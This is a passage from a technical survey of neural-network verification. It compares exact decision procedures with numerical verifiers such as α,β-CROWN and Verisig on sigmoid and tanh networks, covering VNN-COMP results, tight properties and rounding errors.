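| Sigmoid, 6 × 200 | 0.012 | 99 | 83 | 16 |
| Sigmoid, 9 × 100 | 0.015 | 92 | 62 | 30 |
| Sigmoid, small convolutional | 0.014 | 97 | 92 | 5 |
| Tanh, 6 × 100 | 0.006 | 94 | 65 | 29 |
| Tanh, 6 × 200 | 0.002 | 97 | 78 | 19 |
| Tanh, 9 × 100 | 0.006 | 96 | 59 | 37 |
| Tanh, small convolutional | 0.005 | 98 | 75 | 23 |

On the sigmoid network with nine layers, α,β-CROWN proved 62 cases with or without splitting. Shi and colleagues suspect that the bounds were already too loose before the first split, possibly because these networks were not trained to be robust. The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which also depends on the depth, the training method and the permitted change to the pixels.

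The tests on small colour photographs used only queries that a basic version of the method could not prove and an attack could not refute. Splitting made more difference there, raising the number of proofs from 28 to 58 out of 100 for four layers of 100 sigmoid neurons, from 16 to 24 for four layers of 500, and from 6 to 10 for six layers of 100 tanh neurons.

The competition uses larger networks, but sigmoids play a smaller part in them. In the benchmark overview in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), sigmoids occur only in networks that also contain ReLU, and tanh does not occur. The results below for three such benchmarks come from the previous year's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

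| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Queries solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted handwritten digits | 792 | 342,000 to 855,000 | 72 of 72 |
| Database indexing and other computer systems | 1 to 308 | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 of 194 |
| Operation of power grids | 22 to 402 | 4,000 to 680,000 | 63 of 69 |

The rules cap the total time for a benchmark at six hours, or five minutes per query for a benchmark with 72 queries. On the computer-systems benchmark, the second-best tool solved 120 of the 194 queries and another solved 17. The power-grid networks also contain sines, cosines and squares, which the verifier replaces with lines in the same way.

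Numerical verifiers have improved considerably since 2018. That year, Ivanov and colleagues tested *Verisig* on a controller with two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons and a tanh output. The controller drives an underpowered simulated car up a hill, and the property to verify was that it always earns at least 90 points.

*Verisig* uses the fact that g(s) = σ(s·t) equals 1/2 at s = 0 and satisfies the differential equation g′ = t·g·(1 − g). Solving this equation from s = 0 to s = 1 gives σ(t), so a network becomes a sequence of differential equations, one set for each layer. Flow*, an existing program for such systems, then encloses all possible solutions.

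Ivanov and colleagues had to split the range of starting positions into 13 pieces. Flow* verified 12 of them, taking between 465 and 1,424 seconds each, about three hours in total. It failed on the last, where they then found a starting position from which the car scored only 88 points. These times cover roughly 100 steps of the car's motion, and the network runs at every step, so a single query about the network alone would have taken much less time.

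### What an answer "up to δ" guarantees

Bournez and colleagues define a query with a positive tolerance δ. Acc is again the region of wrong outputs. The answer must be "yes" if some input produces an output within δ of Acc, and "no" if every output is more than 2δ away. If the closest output lies between these distances, either answer is acceptable.

Only a "no" answer settles the original query, as with the δ-complete procedures in the section on independent exponentials. A "yes" means only that some output comes within 2δ of Acc.

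In the two-input example with threshold 0.47, the closest output is about 0.008 below the threshold. With δ = 0.01 the answer must be "yes", even though no output reaches 0.47. With δ = 0.003 the answer must be "no", which proves the property. A smaller tolerance can therefore give a proof instead of an uninformative answer if there is some margin.

Bournez and colleagues prove that the problem remains NP-complete for sigmoid and tanh networks with at most six neurons in each hidden layer. Isac and colleagues cite a similar result for the question of whether the largest output is at least −ε rather than 0. Because the problem is in NP, a "yes" answer has a short certificate. An input with a limited number of digits is enough, since nearby inputs give nearby outputs, and a program can evaluate the network there approximately. Schanuel's conjecture is no longer needed, because the method never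 has to confirm an exact equality. A procedure must still search through possible inputs, and every known method for NP-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

A method that is guaranteed to terminate can still be slow. Ivanov and colleagues considered dReach, a program based on the δ-complete procedures of Gao, Avigad and Clarke, but found that it could not handle more than a few dozen variables. They instead chose Flow*, which has no such guarantee but could handle a few hundred.

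### Two tight properties

The network 2σ(x) − σ(2x) has an output of at least 1/2 for every x between 0 and 1, with equality at x = 0. To prove this numerically on an interval from 0 to w, a verifier needs a line below 2σ(x) and a line above σ(2x). With the chord for the first and the tangent at 0 for the second, the lower bound on the output is

2σ(w) − 1/2 − w/2.

For w = 1 this bound is about 0.4621, so the verifier splits the interval. It can prove the right half immediately, using the tangent at x = 1/2 for σ(2x), but the bound for the left half is only 0.4949. Two further splits raise it to 0.4994 and 0.49992, and each time the verifier proves the right half but not the left. The shortfall from 0.5 is about w³/24, so it shrinks by a factor of eight with every split but never reaches 0.

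No other choice of lines helps. To give a bound of 1/2 at x = 0, both lines would have to meet their curves there. The upper line would then need a slope of at least 1/2, which puts it too high at x = w. A verifier that tolerates an error of 10⁻⁶ proves after six splits that the output is at least 0.499999, and stops. Without a tolerance, it continues until it runs out of time or the gap between its bound and 1/2 is too small for its arithmetic to represent.

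The two-input network M = σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) − σ(x₁ + x₂) is harder because its output equals 1/2 along two edges of the unit square. On a box that touches the edge x₁ = 0, a proof would need a line below σ(x₂) and a line above it to coincide along the edge, which is impossible because the sigmoid is curved. All the boxes along the two edges therefore remain undecided. With sides of 1/128, there are 255 such boxes, compared with a single undecided interval in one dimension. Halving the sides roughly doubles the number of undecided boxes.

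A little exact reasoning can settle the one-input case. At x = 0 the output is exactly 1/2, and its first and second derivatives are exactly 0. Ordinary interval bounds show that the third derivative is at least 0.52 for all x between 0 and 1/4, so the output cannot fall below 1/2 there. Two splits cover the rest of the range. This works because the point where the output equals 1/2 is known and the derivatives there are rational. It would not work at a maximum known only as the solution to a system of equations, such as the point (0.2761…, 0.7619…) in the section on independent exponentials.

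ReLU networks do not have this difficulty. One of the competition's benchmarks encodes logic puzzles as ReLU networks whose inputs must be exactly 0 or 1, a condition expressed as an inequality that can hold only with equality. In 2025, α,β-CROWN and two other tools solved all 100 queries in this benchmark. After enough splits every ReLU is a straight line, so the bounds become exact, but a sigmoid stays curved however often one splits it.

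### How often real properties are tight

No one appears to have counted how many real specifications are tight. For an ordinary robustness query, exact equality would be a coincidence, because the smallest difference between two scores depends on thousands of trained weights, and adding any small number to one score would remove the tie. In the power-grid benchmark, the designers adjusted the thresholds based on whether a simple attack found a violation, which gives no reason to expect equality either.

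Some properties are tight by design. Exact equivalence of two networks is tight at every input. Monotonicity, which the computer-systems benchmark includes, requires the larger of two inputs to produce the larger output. As the inputs approach each other, so do the outputs, and the margin vanishes unless the query keeps the inputs a minimum distance apart.

Stability proofs for controllers, another example, use a function V that is 0 at the resting point and must decrease everywhere else. The decrease is 0 at the resting point, so the condition has no margin there. One benchmark in the competition checks the condition only on rings of the form c₁ < V(x) < c₂, which leave out the resting point whenever c₁ is positive. The controller in that benchmark uses ReLU, but designers of sigmoid controllers can leave out the resting point too. They can often replace a tight property with a slightly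 weaker one that has a margin, although the weaker property doesn't cover the region they left out.

### Rounding errors

Near a tie, rounding errors can decide the outcome. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the 2025 competition both without a tolerance and with one of 10⁻⁶. On one benchmark of 200 image queries, without the tolerance, the tool NNV received credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 queries had contradictory answers that both earned points. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong. Rounding may not be the only cause, because on large networks NNV can also use a method whose guarantees are only probabilistic.

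The organisers changed the rules in 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues, a counterexample's input must now meet the specification exactly, and the organisers recalculate the output with fixed software versions. If the output misses the forbidden region by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still receives full points, but the counterexample does not count as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on extremely close cases still depends on numerical details.

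A tight property can even fail on the computer that runs the network. Suppose a program evaluates 2σ(x) − σ(2x) at x = 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic and rounds each sigmoid correctly. It rounds σ(x) to 0.5 and σ(2x) to 0.50000006, so it returns 0.49999994. This violates the property "the output is at least 1/2", which is a theorem about the exact network. Under the rules of 2026, this input could count as a valid counterexample. An exact proof therefore doesn't guarantee a tight property for the software unless someone also accounts for rounding.

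Rounding can also hide a real violation. The output of 2σ(x) − σ(2.00001x) falls about 4·10⁻⁹ below 1/2 near x = 0.0026. That is less than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers just below 1/2, about 3·10⁻⁸. Evaluating the network at x = 0.0026 in 64-bit arithmetic exposes the violation. Higher precision settles this query because the violation is not zero.

To be sure of a proof, a verifier must round every step in the safe direction, as in the first example of this section. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers. Programming errors can also produce false proofs. Shi and colleagues note that an earlier paper reported 96 proofs for the sigmoid network with nine layers of 100 neurons, although counterexamples found by attacks leave at most 92 possible. In the 2025 competition, two tools reported 12 and 18 proofs on a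 benchmark of ReLU networks in which every property is false.

### The sizes side by side

The exact figures in the table are the estimates from the previous section, while the numerical ones are measured results.

| Kind of query | Exact procedures | Numerical verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| One input, or a slice, with one sigmoid layer | 10 to 15 neurons with 32-bit weights | Networks with 33,000 or more parameters, some with a single input (mixed with ReLU), all solved |
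| Two or three inputs | About 3 to 5 neurons with very small whole-number weights | Two layers of 16 neurons with two inputs in 2018, 12 of 13 pieces verified |
| Hundreds of inputs | One neuron, otherwise special cases | Six layers of 200 sigmoid neurons, 83 of 100 proved within 300 seconds each |
| Several sigmoid layers | Termination usually depends on Schanuel's conjecture | Same method, with looser bounds as depth increases |
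| Tight property | Decided, if the query is in an unconditional class | Decided only up to a tolerance |

Given enough time, an exact procedure can decide any query in an unconditional class, even one with no margin. A numerical verifier can decide a query only if the margin is large enough for its bounds and time limit. On the network with six layers of 200 neurons, 16 of the 100 queries remained undecided, and the result does not show whether those properties are true, false or tight.

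For a query with a wide margin, the numerical method is the better choice even on a tiny network. One split was enough to decide the query with threshold 0.47, without any quantifier elimination. The exact procedures become useful when repeated splitting leaves a few boxes undecided. But restricting an exact procedure to those boxes does not make the problem much easier. The formula for 2σ(x) − σ(2x) contains the same exponentials on the interval from 0 to 1/64 as on the whole range from 0 to 1, so the same limits on the number of neurons and inputs apply.
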